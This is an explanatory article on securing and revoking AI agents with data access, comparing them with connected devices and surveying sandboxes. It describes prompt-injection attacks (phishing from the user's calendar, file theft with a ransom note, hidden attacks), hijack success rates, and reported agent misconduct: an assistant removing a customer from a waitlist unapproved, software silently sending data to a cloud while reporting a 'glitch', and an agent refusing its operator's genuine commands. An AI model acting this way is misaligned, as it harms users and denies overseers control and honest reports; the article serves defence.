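# Security and revocation of autonomous AI agents with data access

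## What is an AI agent with access to data, and what does it mean to revoke its authority?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, with little or no approval of each step. Unlike a plain chatbot, which only answers in text, an agent also reads files, queries databases, books appointments and sends email through someone's accounts. Its authority is what it is permitted and able to do on that person's behalf. Revoking that authority means withdrawing it, so that the services holding the person's data refuse the agent's later requests.

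Such agents are already consumer products. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* explains how the company's assistant, Claude, can search and send Gmail messages, create and delete calendar events, and save files to Google Drive. By default the user must approve each action, but on business plans an owner can let members skip approval for some actions. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six government cyber security agencies from five countries, is more cautious and advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A mail assistant is hard to reconcile with that advice because a mailbox holds some of a person's most sensitive data.

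Ruth, a hypothetical manager of a small team, uses an assistant with access to her mail, her calendar and the team's shared drive. On Monday she gives it a single instruction, to prepare Thursday's budget meeting. The assistant has to read what colleagues and suppliers have written about the budget, find an hour when everybody is free, save a summary to the shared drive and send the invitations. Because the mail threads are long, it starts a second agent with the narrower job of going through the suppliers' quotes. Ruth didn't ask for this second agent and may not know it exists. The Australian Signals Directorate points out that some systems create such sub-agents on their own.

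### How a single action happens

A language model produces text and cannot open a mailbox. To get anything done it has to write a tool call, which is a request that the surrounding software run a function. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of a standard for connecting models to outside software, sets out the order of events. For Ruth's assistant it goes roughly like this:

1. The agent software gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it takes. One of them searches mail.
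2. The model picks that tool and writes out the inputs, say the word "budget" and a range of dates.
3. The agent software sends the call to the resource server, the service that holds the data. With the call goes a credential: a secret or signed object that the service accepts as proof of authority.
4. The resource server checks the credential, then runs the search or refuses.
5. The messages come back to the agent software, which adds them to the text in front of the model, and the model picks its next call.

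The assistant may repeat this loop dozens of times before the meeting is ready. In principle, a person can step in before a call goes out. Under the Model Context Protocol, a human "should" always be able to deny a call, but in a technical standard "should" marks a recommendation, and developers decide what form the interaction takes. Ruth handed over the job so that she could go to other meetings, and she will not read every call.

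The agent software normally holds the credential outside the model's text, so nothing the model writes can affect whether it is valid. The resource server checks that. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires the agent software to send its token with every web request. The server must return error 401 if the token is invalid or expired, and 403 if the token is valid but does not cover the operation. Revocation works because the server repeats this check. The Australian Signals Directorate describes how, in systems that check permissions only at start-up, an old "allow" decision stays in effect after the reasons for it have gone.

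### How the assistant got its credential

The crude way would be for Ruth to hand over her password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with this. The application has to store the password, typically in readable form, and gains far more access than it needs. A break-in at any one application exposes everything the password protects. The owner can shut out one application only by changing the password, which shuts out all the others too. OAuth, now the common standard for letting an application use an account, was therefore designed partly to solve a revocation problem.

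OAuth involves four parties. Ruth is the resource owner, the assistant is the client, the resource server holds her mail, and the authorization server issues credentials and records their revocation. In the usual sequence, the assistant sends Ruth's browser to the authorization server, where she signs in without giving the assistant her password and consents to the access it has requested. The authorization server then passes a code back through the browser, and the assistant exchanges the code for an access token, which it presents to the resource server with each request.

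An access token lets its holder use certain parts of a service, usually for a short time. The token's scope lists those parts using labels that the authorization server defines, such as one for reading files and another for writing them. When the access token expires, the assistant can get a new one with a refresh token, a separate credential that it sends only to the authorization server. Ruth does not need to be present, so the assistant can keep working hours after she gave consent. Cancelling only the current access token therefore achieves little if the assistant can get another. How soon a resource server stops accepting a withdrawn token depends on the token's lifetime and on how the server validates it.

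Scopes can permit more than the user intended. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a user who permits an agent to send one particular summary to one particular person. The system then issues a credential that permits sending mail, so the mail service will accept a message to anybody, even though it checks the credential correctly. Scopes also tend to accumulate. When a call fails because the token does not cover it, the Model Context Protocol recommends that the client request a new token for both the old scopes and the missing ones. The authority Ruth wants to withdraw on Thursday may therefore be broader than what she granted on Monday.

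OAuth does not cover every case. Authorization is optional in the Model Context Protocol, and a tool server that runs as a local program is supposed to take its credentials from the machine's settings instead. Practice is also unsettled where OAuth does apply. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes OAuth as the protocol's primary method for authorizing agents. It also requests public comment on how to handle the revocation of an agent's keys and the authority that an agent exercises on someone else's behalf.

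### When somebody else steers the agent

Ruth might want to stop the assistant because she has changed her mind or, more worryingly, because someone else has started giving it orders. Suppose a supplier's email contains a paragraph meant for whatever software reads Ruth's inbox. If the model takes that paragraph, or any other text in the material the agent reads, as a command, this is called a prompt injection.

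*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening system to approve it. Security professionals often compare this to SQL injection, an old attack in which a database executes something a visitor typed into a form. David C thinks the comparison is dangerous. Programmers can reliably make a database keep commands separate from data, but a language model predicts what comes next from a single stream of text, with no built-in boundary between what its operator wrote and what a stranger wrote. Training and filtering can make an attack less likely to work, but David C suspects that no fix will ever prevent these attacks completely.

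The damage comes from the agent's authority, and a useful idea for understanding this long predates language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators had given it permission to write there. It also let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records. Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and had no way to specify which one it was using. A confused deputy is a program that someone induces to misuse its legitimate authority.

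Ruth's assistant has the compiler's problem in a worse form, because it holds her authority and anyone who knows her address can write part of the text that steers it. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an object that both names a file and carries permission to use it, so that a program writing the user's output would use only the access the user had supplied. David C doubts that any such remedy exists for language models, calling them "inherently confusable", and advises using ordinary, non-model safeguards to limit what the system can do. One such safeguard is a sandbox, which restricts the files and network addresses a program can reach. David C also passes on a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The rule is attractive, but the assistant would lose the power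 to write to the drive or send invitations as soon as it opened a supplier's mail, and Ruth wanted an assistant that could read her mail and also do those things.

The resource server can't detect an injection, because the token is genuine, the scope covers the request, and the log shows the request coming from Ruth's own assistant. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical case in which an attacker uses a procurement agent to alter contracts and approve payments, and the records look legitimate enough to delay detection. The user will therefore often have to notice the problem and cut off the agent's access.

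### Four meanings of "stop"

Ruth finds a file in the shared drive that should not be there, and she wants the assistant to stop. That could mean ending the running process, cancelling the task, revoking the assistant's authority, or undoing what it has done. Different software handles each of these, and any one can succeed while the others fail.

Say she quits the program on her laptop. That process ends at once, but the helper agent may be running on a provider's computer, and Zhou and Zhang observe that a delegated agent can carry on after its parent has changed course. The tokens also remain valid, because closing the program does not revoke them at the authorization server. New work may even start without her. OpenAI lets some ChatGPT users set up tasks that begin whenever a new message arrives in a connected Gmail account, whether or not ChatGPT is open on their laptops.

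Cancelling the task is gentler and less certain, because it only requests that running work stop. It removes no authority. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026), a server may ignore the request if it has already finished or if the operation cannot be cancelled, and network delay may make the request arrive too late. Sometimes the software never sends the request. In *Cursor doesn't send MCP cancellation notifications when user clicks cancel button*, a user of the coding tool Cursor reported that tools in that version kept running until they finished or timed out. Even if cancellation works perfectly, the tokens held by Ruth's assistant remain valid, so it can use the same access for its next instruction, whether that comes from her or a stranger.

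To close them, she has to revoke the assistant's access. According to Anthropic, she can do this in the assistant's own settings or in the list of connections in her Google account. Even if the mail service then refuses every new request, the assistant's process can still be running and summarizing messages it read earlier. If the shared drive belongs to a different company and accepts a different token, the assistant can still save the summary there. A request it submitted just before the revocation may also go through because, according to Zhou and Zhang, revoking a credential does not cancel requests a service has already accepted.

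Copies of the data can also remain after a user disconnects an app. OpenAI warns that disconnecting an app does not automatically delete existing chats or saved memories, and Anthropic keeps retrieved data with the chat until the user deletes the chat. Mistral's *What happens to my data if I disconnect a Connector* distinguishes simple connectors, which leave no stored copy of mail or calendar data, from those that keep an index of the user's files on the company's servers. The effect of disconnecting an indexed connector depends on who disconnects it.

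Some vendors promise fast revocation. For example, xAI, the developer of the Grok assistant, tells users that disconnecting will "immediately revoke" its access to their Google account. Taken literally, this means an exposure window of zero. The exposure window measures the speed of revocation as the time between the user's decision to revoke and the last action that any service accepts under the old authority.

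Undoing the effects is another separate task. Ruth can delete the stray file and restore the calendar, but an assistant whose tokens still work can make the same changes again. She cannot undo other effects, such as an invitation that her colleagues have already read. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an ABC News report about an assistant that had made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system to reserve classes. It removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval and could not reverse the removal.

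Undoing the assistant's actions can also conflict with revoking its access. If the assistant has put forty wrong entries in the calendar, the quickest way to clear them may be to have the assistant delete them, which requires the access Ruth wants to withdraw. She can revoke it first and delete the entries by hand, or wait and trust the program that made the errors to fix them, which keeps the exposure window open while it works.

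## How do the risks differ from those of a conventional connected device?

The thermostat and camera in a meeting room both connect to the internet and hold credentials for somebody's account, and a stranger could misuse either of them. Engineers have spent years working out how to secure such devices, and much of that work assumes that a device has a small, fixed job.

### The security model of a device with one job

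*Manufacturer Usage Description Specification* (Lear, Droms and Romascanu, 2019) builds an internet standard on this assumption. Its example is a light bulb, which has to light a room and perhaps take commands through one online service. It doesn't need a printer, a news site or a social network. The manufacturer knows this in advance and can list the access the bulb needs, so the network can block everything else.

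When such a device joins a network, it sends out a web address. A management program on the network fetches the manufacturer's file from that address, checks its signature and turns it into rules for the router or switch. A printer's file might allow print jobs from anywhere, allow access to the settings page only from the local network, and deny all other traffic. These rules mainly protect the printer, though they may also limit what an intruder can do from inside it. The network's administrator decides how much of the file to apply.

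The best-known security failures of conventional connected devices are basic. *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things* (2024), from the European standards body ETSI, gives the example of products shipped with "admin, admin" as their username and password. ETSI's *Consumer IoT Security*, an overview of the closely related standard EN 303 645, puts three measures first: no default passwords, a policy for handling vulnerability reports, and software updates. Finland, Germany, Singapore and other countries have built labelling or certification schemes around EN 303 645. ETSI intends the standard as a baseline against elementary attacks, and it does not focus on prolonged or sophisticated ones.

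Fagan, Megas and colleagues (2020), in *IoT Device Cybersecurity Capability Core Baseline*, drew up a similar list for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A device should have a unique identifier, let only authorized people change its settings, protect the data it stores and sends, and allow its owner to switch off network interfaces it doesn't need. Two further items are close to revocation, as they would let an authorized person restore a secure configuration and make all data on the device inaccessible to everyone, including people who had access before. Resetting a conventional device such as a thermostat is easier than revoking an agent in at least one respect, because the owner knows which device to reset.

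### What an agent adds

Nobody could write a manufacturer's file for Ruth's assistant. She told it to prepare a budget meeting, and the actions it must take depend on what suppliers and colleagues have written. Lear and colleagues exclude general-purpose computers from their scheme for much the same reason, since the makers cannot foresee a specific pattern of communication. An administrator could still allow the assistant to contact only the mail service, the calendar and the shared drive. But this would not stop it from mailing the salary file to a stranger, because the message would leave through the permitted mail service.

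Listing permitted actions instead of permitted services only partly helps. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a mail-sorting agent that a planted message induces to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user misses the deadline. Marking messages as read is part of sorting mail, so a rule against it would interfere with the agent's job.

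A thermostat also takes input from outside, but in a format its programmers fixed. If it expects a temperature and receives a paragraph of prose, it can reject the paragraph, and ETSI's baseline requires input validation. An assistant must accept prose to read mail, so it remains open to prompt injection. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses the term "agent hijacking" for such attacks on agents.

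An agent can also reach more data than a conventional device. A camera can expose what it records, whereas Ruth's assistant can search years of mail, her calendar and the team's files, and use one of them to exploit another. CAISI tested a planted instruction to look up everyone the user was meeting that day and send each of them a phishing email with their name in it. The calendar supplies the names, and the user's own mail account makes the message believable. Another planted instruction told the agent to email the user's five largest files to an outsider, delete the originals and the sent message, and then send the user a ransom demand. This attack relies on the agent's ability to select files, which a camera lacks. Defences against this kind of leak have to cover data that the agent is allowed to read.

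A thermostat and an assistant both keep their authority after its immediate use. A thermostat may hold the same credential for years, far longer than an access token lasts. But that credential only allows it to read and set temperatures, while the assistant can use its own to carry out whatever instruction comes next. Ruth can also unplug the thermostat. ETSI calls a device "isolable" if its owner can take it off the network and lose only the connected functions, as with a smart fridge that keeps food cold without its touchscreen. She can't isolate an assistant that runs on a provider's computer in this way.

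Finally, an AI agent can start helper agents, as Ruth's assistant did, whereas a conventional device such as a thermostat does not start other devices. An owner can walk round a building and count its devices, and Fagan and colleagues want each one to carry a physical identifier that makes this easier. Ruth may have to withdraw her authority from a whole chain of agents that she cannot count.

### How often hijacking works

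CAISI measured hijacking with AgentDojo, a test framework from researchers at ETH Zurich that simulates office work, travel booking, Slack messaging and banking. In each test, the agent works on a legitimate task for its user and encounters planted instructions for a different task. The hijacking succeeds if the agent completes the planted task. CAISI tested the October 2024 upgrade of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was at the time one of the models most resistant to hijacking in AgentDojo's own results.

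The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the office tasks to develop new attacks for this model, and tested them on office tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack worked 81% of the time, so the 11% figure reflected the age of the attacks more than the model's resistance to attack. The new attacks also succeeded in the other three environments, so a real attacker might not need to know much about the victim's setup.

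Repeated attempts also help the attacker, because a model can respond differently to the same input on different occasions. Across five planted tasks, CAISI's average success rate rose from 57% with one try to 80% with 25. The rates varied widely between tasks, and stealing large amounts of data succeeded less often than most. The equivalent problem in devices is repeated password guessing, which ETSI's baseline requires devices to make impracticable, for example by limiting attempts. Ruth's mailbox has no such limit, because it is normal for a supplier to send her 25 emails in a month.

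Dziemian and colleagues report newer results from a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model. The share of successful attempts ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across the 41 scenarios, agents used tools for finance, healthcare or home automation, wrote code, or operated a screen with mouse and keyboard.

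The 81% and 0.5% figures count different things, so the fall from one to the other doesn't necessarily show progress. CAISI reported the success rate of its best attack after development was over, whereas the competition's percentages count every attempt, including the failed experiments that led up to a success. At 0.5%, an attacker succeeds on average once in 200 attempts, and Dziemian and colleagues found that successes against each model kept accumulating at a roughly constant rate. But the participants had advantages that most real attackers lack. They could see the conversation before writing the planted text, and they knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound on what an attacker can do in a single turn, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

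In most of the scenarios, the agent's final answer also had to give the user no hint of the attack. This matters for revocation because Ruth will not withdraw the authority of an assistant that has just given her a sensible summary of her mail. The full log of tool calls may contain the evidence, but Dziemian and colleagues consider such logs too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

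Some attacks worked on many models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks developed against the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but the reverse did not hold. Such attacks resemble a factory password that opens every camera in a product line. A manufacturer can fix that by giving each camera its own password, but nobody has an equally simple remedy for a weakness in how models follow instructions. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the organisers held the competition repeatedly up to August 2026, with scenarios in which the attacker aims to cause irreversible harm such as data theft, data destruction or unintended payments.

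### Agents in control of household devices

People have also begun to put agents in charge of devices, which combines the two sets of risks. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT*, studied a home-automation system they used every day. Three agents, each using a different company's model, ran on a Mac mini, an Android phone and a small Intel computer. They controlled lights, switches, a camera, motion sensors, a speaker and a microphone. The agents communicated through MQTT, a simple messaging protocol common in smart homes, in which every message goes through a central program called a broker.

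Zhan and colleagues measured how soon after an agent's command a monitor could see a confirmed change in the device. The delay averaged about 117 milliseconds over 150 runs and was no more than about 152 milliseconds in 95% of them. A door lock needs about 500 milliseconds to turn, so they conclude that an automatic monitor could intercept a bad command before the lock had finished moving. It could not do so for a solid-state relay, which switches in under five milliseconds. The conclusion is plausible but untested, since they timed a light and built no monitor. They also point out that no human could react fast enough.

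A monitor would need reliable records. In an audit of 100 commands from cooperating agents, every command carried the sender, the time and the details of the action. But the broker accepted repeats of old commands and messages with a false sender, because the default setup did not check where messages came from.

One of the failures affects whether an owner can stop an agent. After the researchers sent a series of forged messages as a test, the coordinating agent began to treat everything on the channel as hostile and refused genuine commands from its operator. A person had to confirm the commands through Telegram, a separate messaging app, before the agent would accept them again. Zhan and colleagues note that a conventional program would not "decide" to distrust a channel because of what the messages contained. The owner of such an agent needs a way to cut it off that doesn't depend on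 its agreement.

In one test, agent software sent data outside the local network without notifying the owner. During ten minutes of ordinary work and 280 operations, no device traffic left the network. The researchers then sent the phone's agent 109 kilobytes of sensor data, more than its model could take in, and the agent software fell back on a cloud service run by Anthropic and sent the data there. The agent reported only a "brief glitch", and the messages between the agents looked the same as before. The only sign was ten address lookups for Anthropic's servers on the network.

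The paper is slightly unclear about whether the phone started with a local or a cloud model. It lists cloud models for all three agents and does not count calls to those models as device traffic, but it also says the phone ran a local model until the fallback. Either way, the software sent household data to a new destination without telling anyone, so an owner who later wanted to withdraw access would not have known to look there.

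A lost connection caused another gap in oversight. When the researchers turned off the phone's Wi-Fi, they could not reach it for 35.7 seconds, during which its agent could neither receive commands nor send records of its actions. Their backup was a USB link meant for software developers, and they expect a phone that switches to mobile data to recover sooner.

Zhan and colleagues argue that where agents run and how they connect matters more for security than any safeguard in the model or the prompt. Their experiment can't show this, because they excluded prompt injection and tested no safeguards. They have better support for their observation that many of the faults they found, such as messages without proof of origin, have long been familiar in industrial control systems. Those faults have established remedies, but the remedies rely on programs having fixed capabilities and predictable behaviour.

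### The robot vacuums

A connected device can expose a lot of data without a hijacked agent. In early 2026, software engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his new DJI Romo robot vacuum with a game controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, and extracted the token that proved he owned it (Popular Science, *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*). The servers accepted the same token for nearly 7,000 other vacuums in 24 countries, so Azdoufal could see through their cameras, switch on their microphones and produce floor plans of their owners' homes. He reported the flaw, and DJI fixed it with updates on February 8 and 10.

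DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* attributes the problem to a "backend validation issue" and reports no evidence that anyone misused customers' data. DJI also says the vacuum is certified to EN 303 645, but does not give the date. Default passwords and missing updates did not contribute to this failure. A manufacturer's traffic file would probably not have helped, because each vacuum was exchanging data with DJI's own servers, and any such file would have to permit that. NIST (2026) has since widened its guidance for manufacturers from the device to the whole product.

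Conventional connected devices, like agents, can expose a lot of private data through a single credential. Lichtenberg (2026), in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*, sees the incident as a warning for companies that give AI systems broad access to their data. He cites a survey by the security company Thales in which only 34% of organisations knew where all their sensitive data was. Thales has an interest in this finding because it sells data protection, but if the figure is even roughly right, most organisations would not know all the sensitive data an agent with broad access might find.

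The two problems differ most in how they can be fixed. Azdoufal's token was genuine and belonged to him, although Zhan and colleagues mention the vacuums as a case of compromised credentials. DJI's servers failed to check which vacuum the token was for, and correcting that check protected every owner from that fault. When someone hijacks Ruth's assistant, the mail service has no such bug to fix, because it checked her token correctly. The weakness is in the model, and if David C is right about prompt injection, nobody will ever fix it completely.

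Conventional devices remain more dangerous in one way, because they can sense and affect the physical world, as Fagan and colleagues point out. The products that ETSI covers include smoke detectors and door locks. Ruth's assistant can lose her a contract, but it can't unlock the building unless somebody connects it to the lock.

### Differences of kind and of degree

The comparison below assumes a single-purpose device and an assistant like Ruth's, with access to mail, files and a calendar.

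| | Connected device | AI agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended actions | The maker can list them in advance | They depend on the task and on what the agent reads | Kind |
| Instructions | They arrive in a fixed format | They can arrive in any text the agent reads | Kind |
| Data within reach | Its own recordings and settings | Several data stores, often covering years | Degree |
| Combining and sending data | It sends set types of data to set services | It can select from several stores and write to anyone | Degree |
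| Authority after use | The credential lasts, for the same few functions | The credential lasts, for whatever instruction comes next | Degree |
| Further agents | None | It may start others and share its authority with them | Kind |
| Physical harm | Direct | Only through devices that it controls | Degree, and usually worse for the device |

Some of these judgements are debatable. A laptop's maker can't list its intended actions either, so this difference is one of kind only when the comparison is with a conventional connected device. Even then, the difference isn't always clear. Lear and colleagues concede that some devices with few uses communicate too broadly for their scheme, and a developer could build an agent with one tool and a few permitted inputs that would behave much more like a thermostat. Starting further agents is also less novel than it looks, since ordinary programs constantly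 start other programs. But they normally hand over a job that a programmer has defined, while Ruth's assistant decided for itself what its helper should do.

The clearest difference in kind is that an agent may follow instructions hidden in the data it reads. Attackers have also taken over conventional devices through faulty input handling, but the manufacturer can fix that fault with an update. Narrowing an agent's job does not remove the problem, because even an agent with a single tool has to read data that a stranger may have written.

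The distinction affects which safeguards are likely to work. In a request for public comment in the Federal Register (2026), NIST says organisations already protect agents with established practices such as least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. This limits the data an agent can reach and the usefulness of a leftover credential, just as it would for a camera. NIST separately lists some newer approaches, including instruction hierarchies, which teach a model to prioritise some sources of instructions over others. It also includes the risk that an agent will pursue the wrong objective with no attacker involved, as the gym-booking assistant did when it removed another customer from the waiting list. Narrower access to the booking system might have prevented that, but better resistance to hijacking would not have.

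## How does software isolate the programs an agent runs?

Ruth's three suppliers have sent their quotes as spreadsheets with different layouts and currencies. Her assistant can compare them most easily by writing and running a short program. Nobody will read the program before it runs, and if one of the spreadsheets contains a prompt injection, the program may do more than compare quotes. A sandbox can limit the damage by restricting what the program can access.

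A sandbox doesn't rely on the model behaving well, but it limits only the programs inside it. When the assistant sends an invitation, the calendar service handles the request on its own computers, where a sandbox around the spreadsheet program has no effect.

### What a sandbox has to restrict

Most of these restrictions depend on the kernel, the core of an operating system. The kernel divides memory and processor time between programs and controls the disk and the network card. To open a file or a network connection, a program asks the kernel to do it by making a system call. The kernel then checks whether the user who started the program has permission. On an ordinary laptop this check offers little protection against an agent, because a program that the assistant starts normally has all of Ruth's permissions and can open her tax return as easily as the quotes.

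A sandbox therefore needs tighter rules for both files and the network. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (October 2025) explains why neither set of rules is enough alone. A program with an open network connection can send out any file it can read, and a program that can change any file may be able to break out of the sandbox and get a network connection.

Passwords and keys need separate attention because they often sit in ordinary files, and an attacker who copies them can use them from another computer. The sandbox should also cap memory, processor time and disk space so that a faulty program can't halt the whole machine.

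Finally, the system calls themselves are a risk. Linux has more than 300, and each runs kernel code that may contain a bug. A program that exploits such a bug can escape the rules the kernel enforces. The methods below differ mainly in how much of the host computer's kernel a hostile program can reach.

### Process sandboxes

The lightest method leaves the program on the user's normal system and has the kernel apply extra rules to it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, does this with Seatbelt, which is built into macOS, and with a tool called bubblewrap on Linux. With the sandbox on, a shell command can read files but can write only inside the project folder, and its network traffic must pass through a proxy that checks the destination. The same rules apply to any program the command starts. This method adds little delay because no second operating system has to start.

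An attacker could escape the sandbox through a flaw in the kernel or a gap in its rules. Claude Code also has a process outside the sandbox that decides whether to apply it to each command. A persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can cause that process to run a command without the sandbox, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*.

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts only shell commands. The agent's file-editing tools, tool servers and hooks (commands that run automatically at set moments) all work directly on the user's machine. A separate package, still in beta, puts the entire agent inside the same kind of sandbox. Anthropic warns that the built-in version alone is not sufficient for fully unattended work.

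One purpose of the sandbox was to reduce approval prompts. Claude Code originally asked before every write, shell command and network connection, and users approved about 93% of the requests. Anthropic concluded that people had stopped paying attention. That is plausible, although users would also approve most requests if most commands were harmless. With the sandbox, prompts fell by 84% in Anthropic's internal use. This figure doesn't show how many harmful commands users had been catching before, or how many the sandbox now blocks.

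Anthropic has also tried replacing the prompts with a second model that reviews each action. That model misses about 17% of the actions in which the agent oversteps its instructions, so the company treats it as an extra layer rather than a substitute for a sandbox.

### Containers

A container gives a group of programs its own view of the computer. On Linux, it combines several kernel features. Namespaces provide a separate process list and network interfaces, control groups cap memory and processor use, and a filter called seccomp blocks chosen system calls. Inside a container, the assistant's spreadsheet program might have access to a small file system containing the three quotes and little else.

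System calls that the filter allows still go directly to the host's kernel (Amazon Science, *How AWS's Firecracker virtual machines work*, 2020). Every container on the machine shares that kernel, so an attacker who finds one serious flaw in it may be able to take over the host and all the other containers.

Blocking more system calls reduces the risk but also breaks programs. This trade-off was one reason Amazon Web Services stopped relying on containers to separate its customers' functions, according to *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020). A trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls, but a typical installation of Ubuntu Linux needs 224. Choosing which calls to block is harder for an agent, because nobody knows beforehand what software it will install.

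Coding agents face a further difficulty when they have to build and run their own containers. Docker's *Why MicroVMs* (2026) says that doing this inside a container requires elevated privileges, which undermine the isolation. Docker sells an alternative, but it also makes the best-known container software, so it has little reason to exaggerate the weaknesses of containers.

Containers add very little overhead. In Young and colleagues' tests, a simple system call took 0.29 microseconds inside a container and 0.22 outside one.

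### gVisor

*Blending Containers and Virtual Machines*, a 2020 study, places isolation methods on a spectrum by how much work they move out of the host's kernel. Google's gVisor is in the middle. It puts a second kernel, the Sentry, between the sandboxed program and the host. The Sentry runs as an ordinary program with few privileges. gVisor intercepts each system call from the sandboxed program, and the Sentry handles it, calling the host only when necessary.

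In the version of gVisor that Young and colleagues tested, the Sentry offered programs 211 of Linux's 319 system calls but used only 55 of the host's. Its engineers had identified the calls that open files and create network connections as common routes for attack, so they left both out of the 55. A separate helper process opens permitted files and hands them to the Sentry.

To reach the host, an attacker would usually have to find a flaw in the Sentry and then another in the small part of the host's kernel that the Sentry can use. gVisor's *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents* calls this defence in depth. The Sentry is also written in Go, a programming language that prevents many of the memory errors common in older kernels.

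The extra kernel slows some operations much more than others. Young and colleagues compared gVisor with runc, Docker's default container software, and measured these times in 2019:

| Operation | Ordinary container | gVisor |
|---|---|---|
| Create and destroy a container | 1.014 s | 1.117 s |
| Simple system call that the Sentry handles alone | 0.29 µs | 0.63 µs |
| Open and close a file in gVisor's own memory | 2.40 µs | 28.4 µs |
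| Open and close a file in the host's memory | 2.40 µs | 518 µs |

The 216-fold slowdown in the last row amounts to about half a millisecond per file, so a program that opens a thousand files on the host would lose half a second. Ruth wouldn't notice that in an assistant that often waits several seconds for its model, but a developer whose agent runs a large test suite might. Young and colleagues also found that loading common Python packages from the host usually took two to four times as long as in an ordinary container. Loading them from gVisor's own memory was much faster.

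gVisor (2021) put the overhead of intercepting a system call at about 800 nanoseconds in production at the Chinese company Ant, compared with about 70 for a native call. The 800-nanosecond figure is probably out of date, because gVisor's *Releasing Systrap* (2023) introduced a faster way of intercepting calls. According to gVisor's *Performance Guide*, the overhead mainly affects programs that constantly make system calls, such as high-performance data stores. gVisor's designers aimed to use only 15 megabytes of memory per sandbox.

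### MicroVMs

A virtual machine gives a program its own kernel, called the guest kernel. The processor's hardware keeps the guest separate from the host, and a program called a virtual machine monitor gives the guest a simulated disk and network card. The designers assume that an attacker may take complete control of the guest kernel, but the attacker would still be inside the virtual machine. The guest can therefore offer its programs every Linux feature, including those a container would filter out.

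Conventional virtual machines typically take seconds to start, and the monitor can be a large target for attackers. QEMU, a widely used monitor, has more than 1.4 million lines of code. MicroVMs use much smaller monitors, such as Amazon's Firecracker, which has about 50,000 lines and imitates only a few devices, including a network card, a disk and part of a keyboard controller. Firecracker relies on KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines. Each microVM has its own Firecracker process, and a wrapper limits that process to 24 system calls, most of which it needs for routine work.

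To escape, an attacker would have to break Firecracker and then get past the wrapper, or find a flaw in KVM. A flaw in KVM could be worse, because KVM is part of the host's kernel. Virtual machines on the same processor also share hardware such as caches, and a program can sometimes infer another's secrets by timing that hardware. Agache and colleagues therefore advise operators to disable some processor features, including the one that lets two programs run on one core at the same time.

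In February 2020, Agache and colleagues reported that a Firecracker microVM starts in under 125 milliseconds and adds about 3 megabytes of memory, compared with about 131 for QEMU. The 3 megabytes cover only the monitor. The guest kernel also uses some of the memory that the operator assigns to the microVM, so the figure isn't directly comparable with gVisor's 15 megabytes. The start-up time isn't comparable with the one second in the table above either, because that second includes Docker's set-up work and the removal of the container.

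Start-up time also depends on what the microVM loads. In the tests, Ubuntu's standard kernel took 900 milliseconds longer than the stripped-down one. Disk access was slow, at about 13,000 small reads a second on hardware capable of more than 340,000, and network speed was about a third of the host's. Agache and colleagues expected to improve both. Neither had been a problem for Amazon, which was already using Firecracker to handle trillions of requests a month.

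### WebAssembly

WebAssembly is a compact instruction format, originally for web browsers, that now also runs on servers. A program called a runtime gives each WebAssembly module its own block of memory and prevents it from reading anything outside that block. The module can't make system calls and can only call functions that the runtime's operator supplies. Ruth's assistant could therefore run its price comparison in a module that receives the contents of three spreadsheets but can't open a file or a network connection.

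The runtime itself is the boundary here, so an attacker would need a flaw in it or in one of the supplied functions to escape. Agache and colleagues considered a related method, in which a language engine such as Google's V8 separates several customers' programs within a single process. They note that this method makes it harder to resist attacks that infer secrets from the processor's behaviour. According to Docker, security bugs also turn up more often in V8 than in mature virtual machine software.

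WebAssembly starts quickly, but its main drawback is limited compatibility with existing programs. Amazon needed to run whatever Linux programs its customers supplied, and language-level isolation couldn't do that. Docker raises the same objection for coding agents, which have to install system packages and run arbitrary shell commands. This matters less for a spreadsheet comparison, where the program has a narrow job and known inputs.

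### What current agent products use

Anthropic uses three of these methods. In the claude.ai chat product, Claude runs code in gVisor on Anthropic's servers. Claude Code uses its process sandbox, and Claude Cowork, a desktop product for general office work, uses a virtual machine. Anthropic chose between them partly based on what the user can judge. A developer can usually tell whether a shell command is dangerous, but Ruth probably can't, so asking her to approve one would achieve little. She needs a boundary that doesn't depend on her judgment.

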